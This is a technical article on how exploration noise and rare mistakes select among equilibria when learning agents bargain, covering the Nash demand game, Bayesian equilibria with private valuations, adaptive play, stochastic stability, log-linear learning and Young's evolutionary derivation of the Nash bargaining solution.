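# Equilibrium selection by exploration noise when learning agents bargain with private valuations

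## Bargaining, private valuations and exploration noise

Agents that learn to bargain by trial and error can settle into many different stable patterns. Some give one side most of the gain, and some waste part of it. Equilibrium selection is the study of which pattern such agents reach. This may depend on exploration noise, the small, persistent rate at which agents try something other than what they currently estimate to be best.

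In one example, a buyer agent and a seller agent, both computer programs, meet several thousand times to trade one item. Each has a reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept, and neither knows the other's. At each meeting, they name their prices simultaneously. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices; otherwise neither gains anything. Each agent shifts its offers toward prices that have earned it good returns so far, but occasionally makes an unusual offer, such as an ask well above the seller's usual price.

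A game consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. Here an action is an offer. If v_B is the buyer's reservation price, v_S the seller's and p the price, a deal pays the buyer v_B − p and the seller p − v_S. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), an experiment with language models as buyer and seller, uses the same payoffs and midpoint rule, which it takes from a 1983 model by Chatterjee and Samuelson. With v_B = 10 and v_S = 4, a deal at 6 pays the buyer 4 and the seller 2, while a deal at 9 pays them 1 and 5. The price only determines how they split the total gain of 6, which they lose if they fail to agree.

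An action is a best reply if no other action would earn the agent more, given what the other agent does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best reply to the rest, and it is strict if every agent would earn less by deviating alone.

### Why bargaining has many equilibria

Suppose for now that nothing is private and both agents know there are ten units to divide. In Nash's demand game (*Two-Person Cooperative Games*, 1953), each agent names the amount it wants. If the demands add up to ten or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get zero. The table below gives the payoffs (seller first, then buyer) when each can demand 3, 5 or 7, with the Nash equilibria in bold.

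| | Buyer demands 3 | Buyer demands 5 | Buyer demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | **3, 7** |
| Seller demands 5 | 5, 3 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| Seller demands 7 | **7, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three bold cells are strict equilibria. An agent that raised its demand would push the total past ten and get nothing, and one that lowered its demand would get less. If the agents can demand any whole number from zero to ten, there are nine strict equilibria, running from a 1–9 split to a 9–1 split. Three more equilibria are not strict. In two of them, one agent gets all ten units. In the third, both agents demand all ten and get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because any demand earns nothing against a partner that demands all ten.

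The definition of equilibrium therefore leaves the outcome of the bargain open. Wicks (2012) points out in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* that most equilibrium concepts yield sets of equilibria, so learning agents typically face a selection problem. The questions are which equilibrium the learners reach and whether it is a good one. An equilibrium is good here if the agents capture all of the available gain, even if they divide it unfairly, as in a 9–1 split.

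Chance demands in the early meetings can determine which split the agents reach. If the seller happens to demand 7 at first, the buyer's demands of 5 fail and its demands of 3 succeed. The buyer gradually shifts to demanding 3, which makes 7 the seller's best demand from then on. If the buyer had happened to demand 7 early on instead, the same two learning rules would have ended at the opposite split.

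Noise can break such a pattern. Suppose the buyer, now used to demanding 3, tries 5 in several meetings close together. Each time, the seller's demand of 7 earns nothing. If this happens in more than two out of seven meetings, the seller earns more by demanding 5, and the pattern can shift to the even split. H. Peyton Young showed in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) that when mistakes become very rare, a population of simple learners will typically play one coordination equilibrium almost all the time, an outcome he called stochastically stable. His approach uses mistakes to select among equilibria, whereas trembling-hand perfection only tests whether a given equilibrium survives them.

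### Types and Bayesian equilibrium

In the opening example, neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other. Game theorists call an agent's private valuation its type. The buyer with a reservation price of 10 and the one with a reservation price of 4 are two types of the same buyer, and the seller must choose an ask without knowing which it faces. In *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), a strategy is therefore a rule that gives a player's bid as a function of its true value, rather than a single offer.

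Jensen, Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2003), in *The Evolution of Conventions under Incomplete Information*, give the definitions in the form that learning theory needs. Let b(β) be the probability that the opponent is of type β, and let q_β(c) be the probability that this type takes action c. An agent of type α that takes action r then expects

U_α(r, q) = Σ_β b(β) Σ_c u(r, c, α, β) q_β(c),

where u is its payoff when the actions and types are as listed. In words, it averages over the types it might meet and over what each of them does. A Bayesian equilibrium assigns an action to every type of every agent so that each action maximises this expected payoff. It is strict if each type has only one such action.

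In a small version of the buyer-seller problem, the seller's reservation price is 0 or 6 and the buyer's is 4 or 10. All four pairings are equally likely, and all offers are in whole units. Trade offers a gain in three of the pairings: 4 units when the seller is at 0 and the buyer at 4, 10 units when the seller is at 0 and the buyer at 10, and 4 units when the seller is at 6 and the buyer at 10. The two rows of the next table are both Bayesian equilibria.

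| | Seller at 0 | Seller at 6 | Buyer at 4 | Buyer at 10 | Average gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prices | asks 3 | asks 7 | bids 3 | bids 7 | 4.5 |
| One price | asks 5 | asks 10 | bids 0 | bids 5 | 2.5 |

In the two-price equilibrium, every worthwhile trade happens. The seller who values the item at 0 sells to the low buyer for 3 and to the high buyer for 5, the midpoint of 3 and 7, and so makes 4 on average. If it asked 7, it would sell only to the high buyer and average 3.5, so it has no reason to imitate the higher-cost seller. In the one-price equilibrium, only the seller who values the item at 0 and the buyer who values it at 10 ever trade, and two of the three worthwhile trades fail. Neither of the other two types can fix this by changing only its own offer. For example, the buyer who values the item at 4 would have to bid at least 5 to get it.

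The one-price equilibrium is not strict, since the excluded types earn zero from a range of offers and are indifferent between them. But strict equilibria can also be wasteful, and the example in Jensen et al. does not rely on such indifference. It is a version of the game of Chicken in which each player acts toughly or cautiously, and only that player knows how much it gains by being tough against a cautious opponent.

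When both players know the payoffs, this game has two strict equilibria, each with one tough and one cautious player, and the players waste nothing in either. Private payoffs add a third strict equilibrium, in which players with much to gain act tough and those with little to gain act cautiously. With two equally likely types on each side, half of all meetings in this third equilibrium are wasteful, because either two tough players clash and both lose or two cautious players leave the prize unclaimed. Jensen and colleagues conclude that private information makes equilibrium selection matter more, because selection then determines how much the players waste as well as who gets the larger share.

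### Why learning agents explore

An agent that learns from its own payoffs finds out only about the offers it makes. A seller that always asks 5 and makes the sale will never discover that the buyer would have paid 7. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may miss a better action whose current estimate is low. Bargaining adds another reason to explore, because the partner is also learning and may now accept an offer it previously refused.

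Two forms of exploration are standard. Both start from Q(a), the agent's running estimate of what action a earns, and turn the estimates into a policy, the mapping from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Under epsilon-greedy exploration the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimate. With n actions available, this gives

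P(a) = 1 − ε + ε/n for the action with the highest estimate, and P(a) = ε/n for every other action.

Under softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, the agent takes each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ).

The temperature τ sets the amount of noise. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly among its actions, and as the temperature falls toward zero it almost always takes the best one.

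Epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration differ in how often they produce each mistake. Suppose the buyer always demands 5 of the ten units, so that the seller's demands of 3, 5 and 7 earn 3, 5 and 0. With ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy seller demands 3 and 7 in about 3.3 per cent of meetings each, although demanding 3 loses 2 units and demanding 7 loses 5. A softmax seller at temperature 1 demands 3 in about 12 per cent of meetings and 7 in 0.6 per cent. At temperature 0.5, it demands 3 in 1.8 per cent of meetings and 7 in about one in 22,000. As the noise shrinks, mistakes with larger losses become rarer relative to those with smaller losses under softmax, while the ratio stays the same under epsilon-greedy. A theory that predicts the outcome from the most likely mistakes may therefore give different answers for the two rules.

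Exploration that never stops also changes what counts as a best reply, because each agent faces a partner that errs. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) defines an epsilon-greedy best response as the best policy among those that keep exploring at rate ε, and an epsilon-greedy Nash equilibrium as a combination of such responses. In the game with three demands, the 7–3 split stops being an equilibrium of this kind once ε exceeds two thirds, because a partner who usually demands 3 then strays so often that demanding 5 earns more than demanding 7. At the much lower rates common in practice, all three splits remain equilibria, and the noise affects which one the agents reach. Martucci and colleagues make the general point that persistent exploration not only collects samples but can also influence which outcomes appear in the long run.

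### Fixed private goals and redrawn valuations

"Private valuations" can describe two different situations. In the first, which involves fixed private goals, the same agents meet repeatedly and their valuations never change. For example, a supplier's agent and a customer's agent might renegotiate the same contract every week, with the supplier's cost always 0 and the customer's value always 10. Neither agent knows the other's number, but each has only one type. They therefore play an ordinary game with ordinary Nash equilibria, and privacy limits only the information that their learning rules can use.

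*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies learning in games with fixed payoff functions. Its model covers the case in which a player sees its own realised payoff but not its opponents' payoffs or actions. The paper also reviews earlier results on learning rules that rely on a player's own payoffs and still select the pure equilibrium with the highest total welfare in most games that have a pure equilibrium. Players can therefore reach an efficient outcome without knowing each other's goals, as long as those goals don't change.

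In the second situation, the agents get new valuations each round. *Used Car Salesbots* gives the buyer and seller new reservation prices in every trial. The supply-chain game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also redraws valuations, randomly making the buyer a high or low type that only the buyer observes. A strategy must then specify what every type does, and the relevant equilibrium is Bayesian. In the earlier example, a pair of agents that has found a good price for a cost of 0 and a value of 10 has solved only one of the four pairings, and that price may keep the other types from trading.

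Private valuations also make learning harder. A seller that receives a low bid cannot tell whether the buyer has a low valuation or has a high one and has learned to bid low. Jensen and colleagues remove this difficulty by assuming that everyone learns both players' types after each round. They explain that without this assumption, a chance run of one type could shift the other side's expectations, and play could drift away from an equilibrium without anyone making a mistake. Two bargaining programs with good reason to hide their valuations would not normally reveal them.

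For these reasons, a theorem about fixed private goals needs a new proof before it applies to redrawn valuations, and some of the conclusions reverse. Two questions recur in this subject. The first is whether exploration noise leads bargaining agents to efficient outcomes or can keep them in wasteful ones. The second is whether the theorems that answer this for small games, with a separate table entry for every situation, also apply to agents whose policies are large neural networks.

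## How rare mistakes single out one equilibrium

Trembling-hand perfection removes some implausible equilibria but keeps every strict one, so it cannot select between an even split and a 7–3 split. The theories that can do so date from 1990 onward and assume that agents keep making mistakes while they learn.

### Trembling-hand perfection

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced trembling-hand perfection. A player intends one action, but its hand may tremble and pick another. For games in which everyone acts once and at the same time, van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives a compact definition. A combination of strategies s is perfect if there is a sequence of combinations s¹, s², s³, … such that

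- every combination in the sequence gives every action a positive probability,
- the sequence converges to s, and
- each player's strategy in s is a best reply to every combination in the sequence.

In other words, each player's strategy must remain optimal when the others make small mistakes. One pattern of vanishing mistakes is enough to pass.

Two of the twelve equilibria in the demand game with whole-number demands fail the test. In one, the seller demands all ten units and the buyer demands zero. The buyer would do better to demand 1, because the seller will sometimes demand 9 or less by mistake.

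The equilibrium in which both players demand 10 and get nothing passes the test. Suppose each player demands zero by mistake with probability δ, and makes each of the other mistakes with the much smaller probability δ². Demanding 10 then earns 10δ on average and demanding 9 earns 9δ + 9δ², so 10 is the best demand whenever δ is below one ninth. It is odd to assume that zero is the most likely mistake, since demanding zero never earns anything. Roger Myerson's stricter test, properness, requires mistakes that earn less to be much rarer than mistakes that earn more, and it removes this equilibrium.

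The nine strict equilibria pass both tests, as all strict equilibria do according to *Lecture 4* (Weibull, 2015). At the 7–3 split, a seller who demands 7 earns at least 7(1 − δ) if the buyer strays with total probability δ. A lower demand earns at most 6, and a higher one earns something only when the buyer strays. Demanding 7 is therefore best if the buyer strays less than one time in seven, and as mistakes become vanishingly rare, their probability eventually falls below any such limit. Van Damme observes that a strict equilibrium passes every test of this kind that theorists had proposed, and that many games have several strict equilibria.

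### Adaptive play

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proposed in 1990 that mistakes should be part of the learning process itself. Learning then never settles permanently and, as Wicks explains, tends to move from one equilibrium to another. In 1993, *The Evolution of Conventions* and Mailath, Kandori and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* turned this idea into a method for selecting an equilibrium. Both papers study mistakes that can occur in every period, rather than a single disturbance from which the players recover.

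Young's learning model, adaptive play, is easiest to follow in a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one in which both hunters choose stag and one in which both choose hare, and both hunters prefer the first. If a hunter believes that the other will choose stag with probability p, stag earns 4p on average and hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above three quarters.

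Adaptive play proceeds in rounds:

1. Each hunter has access to a record of the other's last m choices. Let m be 60.
2. Each draws a random sample of s choices from that record, independently of the other hunter. Let s be 20.
3. Each treats the sample as a forecast and picks a best reply to it, choosing at random if two actions are equally good.
4. With a small probability ε, a hunter makes a mistake and takes the other action instead.
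5. The new choices enter the records and the oldest ones drop out.

Wicks uses epsilon-greedy mistakes in step 4, so agents take the wrong action at rate ε/2 rather than ε. This changes the speed of the process but not the equilibrium it selects.

The process is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, which here consists of the two records. A memory of four rounds gives 256 possible states, and a memory of 60 gives 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶.

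Without mistakes, only two of these states last forever. If both records contain only stag, every sample does too, and both hunters choose stag again. The same holds for hare. These two states are the game's conventions. If the sample is a small enough part of the memory, the process ends in one of them, and which one depends on the early rounds.

Mistakes make any sequence of choices possible, so the chain can move from any state to any other, including from one convention to another. The share of time it spends in each state therefore approaches a fixed value regardless of where it started. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as ε goes to zero.

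### Resistances, trees and the selected convention

Suppose both hunters have hunted stag for 60 rounds, and the first then hunts hare by mistake four times. If the second hunter draws all four mistakes, its sample holds 16 stags and 4 hares. The expected payoff is 4 × 16/20 = 3.2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it continues with stag. If there is a fifth mistake and it draws that too, the expected payoff from stag falls to 4 × 15/20 = 3, and it may choose hare. Without any further mistakes, it may keep drawing those five and choosing hare until the first hunter's samples also favour hare. Such a run of samples is unlikely, but its probability does not shrink as ε does.

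It takes 15 mistakes for the hunters to leave the hare convention. With 14 stags in the sample, the expected payoff from stag is only 2.8, and with 15 it equals the payoff from hare.

The numbers 5 and 15 are resistances. In general, a move from state z to state z′ has resistance r if its probability shrinks in proportion to εʳ as ε goes to zero (Pradelski, 2015, *Distributed Dynamics and Learning in Games*). A move that needs no mistake has resistance 0. The resistance between two conventions is the smallest total resistance along any path from one to the other.

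With two conventions, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable. In the stag hunt, leaving hare takes 15 mistakes and leaving stag takes 5, so hare is stochastically stable even though both hunters would be better off with stag. The ratio of time spent in stag to time spent in hare shrinks roughly as ε¹⁰.

With more than two conventions, the process may reach one by way of another, so comparing pairs is not enough. Young's theorem accounts for this using rooted trees. A tree rooted at convention A is a set of arrows, one leaving each convention except A, such that following the arrows from any convention leads to A. Its resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. The stochastic potential of A is the smallest resistance of any tree rooted at A, and the stochastically stable conventions are those with the lowest stochastic potential.

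Pradelski works through a case with three conventions. The resistances are as follows.

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 1 | 2 |
| From B | 2 | – | 3 |
| From C | 1 | 1 | – |

Three trees lead to A. In the first, B and C both point to A, for a total resistance of 2 + 1 = 3. In the second, C points to B and B to A, and the total is also 3. In the third, B points to C and C to A, and the total is 4. The stochastic potential of A is the smallest of these totals, 3. The smallest total is 1 + 1 = 2 for B and 4 for C, so B is selected.

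The trees reduce a problem with perhaps 10³⁶ states to one with a handful of conventions. Computing the long-run shares directly for ever smaller ε is less reliable. Wicks gives a five-state chain in which two states each have a true limiting share of one third. At ε = 0.001, Mathematica computed their shares as 37 per cent each and Matlab as 31 per cent, because rounding errors distort probabilities as small as ε⁵. Wicks and his co-author Amy Greenwald therefore devised an exact algorithm, which repeatedly merges groups of states until only one is left.

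### Risk dominance

Hare wins in this example because it is the safer choice for a hunter who is unsure what the other will do. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose either action, stag pays 2 on average and hare pays 3. In a symmetric two-action game, game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its action pays more on average against a player who is equally likely to choose either action. A player also loses more by being the only one to leave the risk-dominant equilibrium. A hunter who alone switches from hare to stag loses 3, while one who alone switches from stag to hare loses 1.

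Adaptive play selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action coordination games if the sample is large enough for the two mistake counts to differ. In the stag hunt, the selected equilibrium depends on the payoff from a hare, h, which is between 0 and 4. Leaving stag takes about 20(1 − h/4) mistakes and leaving hare takes about 5h, so the counts are equal at h = 2. Adaptive play therefore selects the efficient convention, stag, if a hare is worth less than half as much as a shared stag, and the inefficient one, hare, if it is worth more than half.

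The safer equilibrium can also be the more efficient one. In a keyboard game that Wicks takes from Young, two players earn 5 each if both adopt the DVORAK layout, 4 each if both adopt QWERTY, and nothing if they differ. With samples of 20, leaving DVORAK takes 12 mistakes and leaving QWERTY takes 9, so rare mistakes select DVORAK, the better layout.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached the opposite conclusion about games like the stag hunt in their 1988 theory of rational play. They considered both risk dominance and the players' shared preference, but put the shared preference first because, they argued, rational players can trust each other to choose what is best for all. Van Damme is not fully convinced, and cites Robert Aumann's view that talking before the game cannot create trust that was not already there. Adaptive play does not involve this trust, because each hunter responds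 only to a sample of what the other did.

### Waiting times

Stochastic stability describes the very long run, which may be too long to matter. Leaving a convention with resistance r takes roughly 1/εʳ rounds. At ε = 0.05, leaving stag takes about 3 million rounds (20⁵), and leaving hare takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ (20¹⁵).

These figures show how the waits grow as mistakes become rarer, but they are poor forecasts at a fixed ε. They are calculated as if the mistakes had to happen in one particular set of rounds, whereas five mistakes can fall in a sample of twenty in 15,504 ways. At ε = 0.05, about one sample in 390 contains five or more mistakes by chance. One such sample does not complete the switch, but the stag convention can break far sooner than 3 million rounds. The corresponding figure for 15 mistakes is one sample in 2.7 × 10¹⁵, so the hare convention would outlast any practical run. Hunters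 who start with stag may therefore keep it for a while, but once they switch to hare they will stay there.

Lower mistake rates make the starting point matter more. At ε = 0.01, only about one sample in 750,000 contains five mistakes, so two agents that begin with stag may well keep playing it throughout a long training run and never reach the convention that the theory predicts.

Pradelski treats the speed of convergence as a first check on whether a learning model can describe real behaviour. A model fails if its expected convergence time grows exponentially with the number of players. The model of Mailath and colleagues, in which all members of a population play one another, has this problem. If 100 hunters each best-reply to the others' choices in the previous round, about 25 of them must err in the same round to leave the stag convention. At ε = 0.05 this happens about once in 55 billion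 rounds, and larger populations take longer.

Glenn Ellison found two ways to sharpen the estimates. The first, in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), was to place the players around a circle and let each interact only with its neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in such a ring. A hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so chooses hare. If two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake in the same round, both stay with hare, and the hunters on either side join them in the next round. The block grows by two hunters per round and fills the ring in 49 rounds. At ε = 0.05, some adjacent pair errs together every few rounds. The wait therefore falls from billions of rounds to dozens, and it stays bounded as the population grows.

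Local interaction speeds up the move only toward the risk-dominant convention. A block of stag hunters in a ring of hare hunters shrinks from both ends, because the stag hunters at its edges each have a neighbour who hunts hare. In this game, players therefore reach the worse outcome sooner on a sparser network.

In 2000, Ellison added a test for stochastic stability that doesn't require drawing trees and also bounds the expected waiting time. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes needed to leave it. Its coradius is the smallest number needed to reach it from whichever convention requires the most. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one, and the expected time to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the coradius. Hare meets this condition, with radius 15 and coradius 5. So does B in the example with three conventions,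 with radius 2 and coradius 1.

The condition is sufficient for stochastic stability but not necessary. Ellison's refined version accounts for other conventions where the process can pause on the way. When such pauses are possible, the mistakes need not come close together, so the transition is much faster than the total number of mistakes suggests. For example, ten successive changes that each take one mistake can happen fairly quickly, even though a single change that takes ten mistakes at once may never happen.

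### Log-linear learning

All mistakes are equally likely in adaptive play, but log-linear learning makes a mistake rarer the more payoff it loses. One randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. The player chooses by the softmax formula at temperature τ, using the payoff each action would earn against the others' current actions instead of learned estimates.

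For one class of games, the long-run behaviour of this rule has an exact formula. A game is a potential game if a single function Φ tracks everyone's incentives: whenever one player changes its action, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's own payoff. The long-run share of time that log-linear learning spends at a combination of actions x is then

exp(Φ(x)/τ) / Σ_y exp(Φ(y)/τ),

where the sum runs over all combinations y. As τ goes to zero, the whole share goes to the combinations with the highest potential.

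The stag hunt is a potential game. We can set its potential Φ to 0 when one hunter chooses stag and the other hare. If the lone stag hunter switches to hare, its payoff rises from 0 to 3, so Φ is 3 when both hunt hare. If the hare hunter switches to stag instead, its payoff rises from 3 to 4, so Φ is 1 when both hunt stag. At temperature 1, both hunt hare 81 per cent of the time and both hunt stag 11 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the shares are about 98 and 2 per cent.

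Log-linear learning therefore selects the same convention as adaptive play, for a related reason. One mistake by either hunter is enough to start a switch, because each responds to the other's latest action instead of a sample of twenty. The mistake lowers that hunter's payoff by 1 if the switch is away from stag and by 3 if it is away from hare.

The potential measures the players' individual incentives, so it need not be highest where their total payoff is highest. In the stag hunt, the total payoff is highest where Φ is only 1. Pradelski gives the well-known example of traffic, where drivers choosing their routes play a potential game, but the pattern that log-linear learning favours can leave everyone with needlessly long journeys. Charging drivers for the congestion they cause can correct this, but someone with an overview of the whole network has to set the charges.

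### Mistake rates that depend on the state

The results for adaptive play assume that agents err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the results depend heavily on this assumption. They argued that if mistakes represent experiments, agents should experiment less when they are doing well or have a lot of experience.

In their example, a population plays a game in which both players earn 8 if both choose action 1 and 6 if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the player who chose action 1 earns 0 and the other earns 4. Action 1 is the best reply only if more than 60 per cent of the others choose it, so equal mistake rates select action 2, the less efficient convention. But when everyone chooses action 1, players already earn the most the game offers and have little reason to experiment.

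Bergin and Lipman set the mistake rate to εᵃ in states where action 1 is the best reply and to ε where action 2 is. In a large population of N players, about 40 per cent must make mistakes to leave the efficient convention, in which everyone plays action 1, and about 60 per cent to leave the other. The probabilities of leaving shrink roughly as ε to the power 0.4aN and 0.6N respectively. If a is greater than 3/2, the efficient convention becomes harder to leave and the selection reverses. In the stag hunt with samples of twenty, the corresponding exponents are 5a and 15, so the reversal requires a to be greater than 3. If ε is 0.05 around the hare convention, the rate around the stag convention would have to be below about 1 in 8,000.

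Their theorem extends this to any learning process with finitely many states. Without mistakes, the process may have many long-run distributions, one for each convention and for every mixture of conventions. If mistake rates can vary freely between states, rare mistakes rule out none of these distributions, because for each one there are rates that all go to zero and under which the process with mistakes settles arbitrarily close to it. This holds however a mistake changes the agents' behaviour, as long as the mistakes make every state reachable, their effect fades smoothly as the rates vanish, and the rate in one state affects only departures from that state.

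The theorem relies on error rates that shrink at different speeds. If agents err ten times as often in one state as in another, and the ratio stays at ten as both rates fall, the resistances remain the same and so does the selected convention. Moderate differences between agents or situations therefore don't affect selection in the limit. At the fixed rates that real programs use, a factor of ten can still change waiting times considerably.

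Bergin and Lipman argued that theorists need a model of why mistakes happen, which would restrict the mistake rates. Van Damme and Weibull developed such a model in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002). Players can make mistakes rarer by taking more care, but taking care reduces their payoff, so they take more of it where a mistake would lose more. As *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) summarises the result, mistakes are then rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which reinforces the original selection. The 2005 paper adds that the result does not require care to reduce payoffs, because it comes from players attending to their payoff losses when they set their mistake rates.

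These two accounts of mistakes make opposite predictions in the stag hunt. If agents experiment less when their payoff is high, they err less at stag, where they earn 4, than at hare, where they earn 3. But if they err less when a mistake loses more, they err less at hare, where a mistake loses 3, than at stag, where it loses 1. Softmax exploration follows the second pattern: at temperature 0.5, an agent with accurate estimates makes the wrong choice in about 12 per cent of rounds at stag and 0.25 per cent at hare. The selected convention therefore depends on what drives exploration as well as on the payoffs.

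For artificial agents, we can read at least part of how mistake rates vary between states from the code. An epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed ε explores at the same rate in every state, as adaptive play assumes, although a neural policy's mistake rates can also depend on its training. Many programs reduce exploration over time, and this can matter as much as differences between states. Lawrence Blume, whose 1995 paper Bergin and Lipman discuss, studied mistake rates that fall quickly with the number of visits to a state. Under such rates, agents rarely leave the states they happen to visit early, and many long-run outcomes are possible again.

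## Bargaining when valuations are known

H. Peyton Young applied adaptive play to Nash's demand game in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). In each round, a seller from one population meets a buyer from another, and each responds to a sample of the other side's past demands. Each side's valuation of a given share stays fixed.

Every convention in this game divides the whole pie. With ten units and whole-number demands, the conventions are the nine strict equilibria. The wasteful equilibrium in which both sides demand ten is not a convention, because every demand is an equally good reply to a demand of ten, so play drifts away from it even without mistakes.

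Noise therefore determines how the two sides divide the pie, and wastes part of it only through the mistakes themselves. Suppose each side makes a mistake in 5 per cent of meetings, choosing uniformly at random among the eleven possible demands. At the even split, about one meeting in 22 ends without a deal. This loss disappears as the mistake rate goes to zero.

### The split that is hardest to leave

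Suppose both sides draw samples of 60 demands and have settled on a 7–3 split in the sellers' favour. Some buyers then demand 4 by mistake. If these demands make up a share p of a seller's sample, demanding 7 earns 7(1 − p) on average and demanding 6 earns 6 for certain. The seller gives way once p reaches one seventh, which takes 9 mistakes. A buyer would give way only if sellers' mistaken demands of 8 made up a third of its sample, because it would give up one of only three units. The side with the larger share gives way after fewer mistakes, so the most likely move from 7–3 is to 6–4.

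| Split | 5–5 | 6–4 | 7–3 | 8–2 | 9–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The same numbers apply when the buyers have the larger share. In the least-resistance tree rooted at 5–5, each of the other eight splits leads to the one a unit closer to the middle, for a total resistance of 68. A tree rooted at 6–4 omits the 10 mistakes needed to leave 6–4 but adds the 12 needed to leave 5–5, for a total of 70, so the even split is selected when mistakes are rare.

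For the general case, let a share x of the pie be worth u(x) to side X, and let the rest be worth v(1 − x) to side Y. Both functions are zero for an empty share and rise with the share, but never at an increasing rate. Let δ be the smallest unit of demand. If mistaken demands by Y for δ more make up a share p of X's sample, X compares (1 − p)u(x) from standing firm with u(x − δ) from giving way. It gives way when

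p ≥ [u(x) − u(x − δ)] / u(x) ≈ δ u′(x)/u(x),

where u′ is the slope of u. By the same reasoning, Y gives way when p reaches about δ v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

Mistakes in the other direction matter much less. If Y sometimes asks for δ too little, X can gain by asking for more, but it then gets nothing whenever Y makes its usual demand. X takes that risk only if such mistakes fill nearly its whole sample. The cheapest escape from the division x therefore needs a share of mistakes of about

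δ × min{ u′(x)/u(x), v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x) }.

*Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) gives a version of Young's proof that starts from this minimum. As x rises, the first ratio falls and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. A tree in which every other convention points one step toward that division uses only the lowest-resistance escapes, and no tree with another root has a lower total resistance.

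The division that satisfies u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x) also maximises the product u(x)v(1 − x). This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived in 1950 from axioms that a reasonable agreement should satisfy. Young's agents reach the same division by responding to samples of past demands, without any such axioms.

Suppose that u(x) = x and v(y) = √y. Side Y is risk-averse, because half the pie for certain is worth 0.71 to it and an even chance of the whole pie is worth 0.5. The ratio of marginal utility to utility is 1/x for X and 1/(2(1 − x)) for Y. These are equal at x = 2/3, so Y gets one third. With demands in hundredths, X abandons the even split when mistakes make up 2 per cent of its sample, and Y abandons it at about 1 per cent. Y is therefore more likely to concede until its share falls to one third, where both thresholds are 1.5 per cent.

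These thresholds are small, and the selection fails if the samples are too small to reflect them. With demands in hundredths, linear payoffs and samples of 20, a single mistake is enough to move play away from any division. All divisions between roughly 20–80 and 80–20 are then stochastically stable, and play moves among them. The Nash solution emerges only when the samples are large relative to the number of possible demands.

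The derivation doesn't require either side to know what the pie is worth to the other. Each agent uses its own payoffs and a record of demands, so the result also covers fixed private goals. *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya, 1994) makes this ignorance explicit and extends the analysis to three or more bargainers, some of whom could produce part of the surplus without the rest. Under its conditions, the players learn to reach the core, the set of divisions in which no subgroup gets less than it could earn alone. If the players make only small mistakes, the stable outcomes approach the core division with the highest product of payoffs. For example, suppose three players with linear payoffs can earn 12 together, the first two can earn 10 without the third, and no other subgroup can earn anything. The third player can then get at most 2, and the selected division is 5, 5 and 2.

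### Where bargaining power comes from

Two sides with identical payoffs can end up with unequal shares if one samples more past demands than the other. When X draws samples of size s_X and Y of size s_Y, it takes about s_X δ u′(x)/u(x) mistakes to make X concede and about s_Y δ v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x) to make Y concede. These numbers are equal at the division that maximises u(x)^(s_X) · v(1 − x)^(s_Y), so sample size acts as bargaining power. With linear payoffs, a side that samples 60 demands gets three quarters of the pie from a side that samples 20. The side with the larger sample gets more because a few unusual demands are less likely to make it concede. Young's convergence proof requires that neither side samples more than half of the available record.

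The rules of the game can also shift the outcome, sometimes against the side they seem to favour. In *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, when the demands of two sides, X and Y, leave part of the pie unclaimed, each side receives a fixed fraction of the remainder, θ_X or θ_Y. In the long run, the stable division is close to a weighted Nash solution with weights 1 − θ_X and 1 − θ_Y, so a higher θ_X reduces X's share. With linear payoffs, if X collects 60 per cent of any remainder and Y collects 20 per cent, X ends up with one third of the pie.

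The reason is clearest when X collects the entire remainder. If Y makes its usual demand, X loses nothing by lowering its own, because it gets the difference back. One mistaken high demand by Y in X's sample is therefore enough to make X ask for less. Y doesn't get the difference back, so it takes longer to lower its demand.

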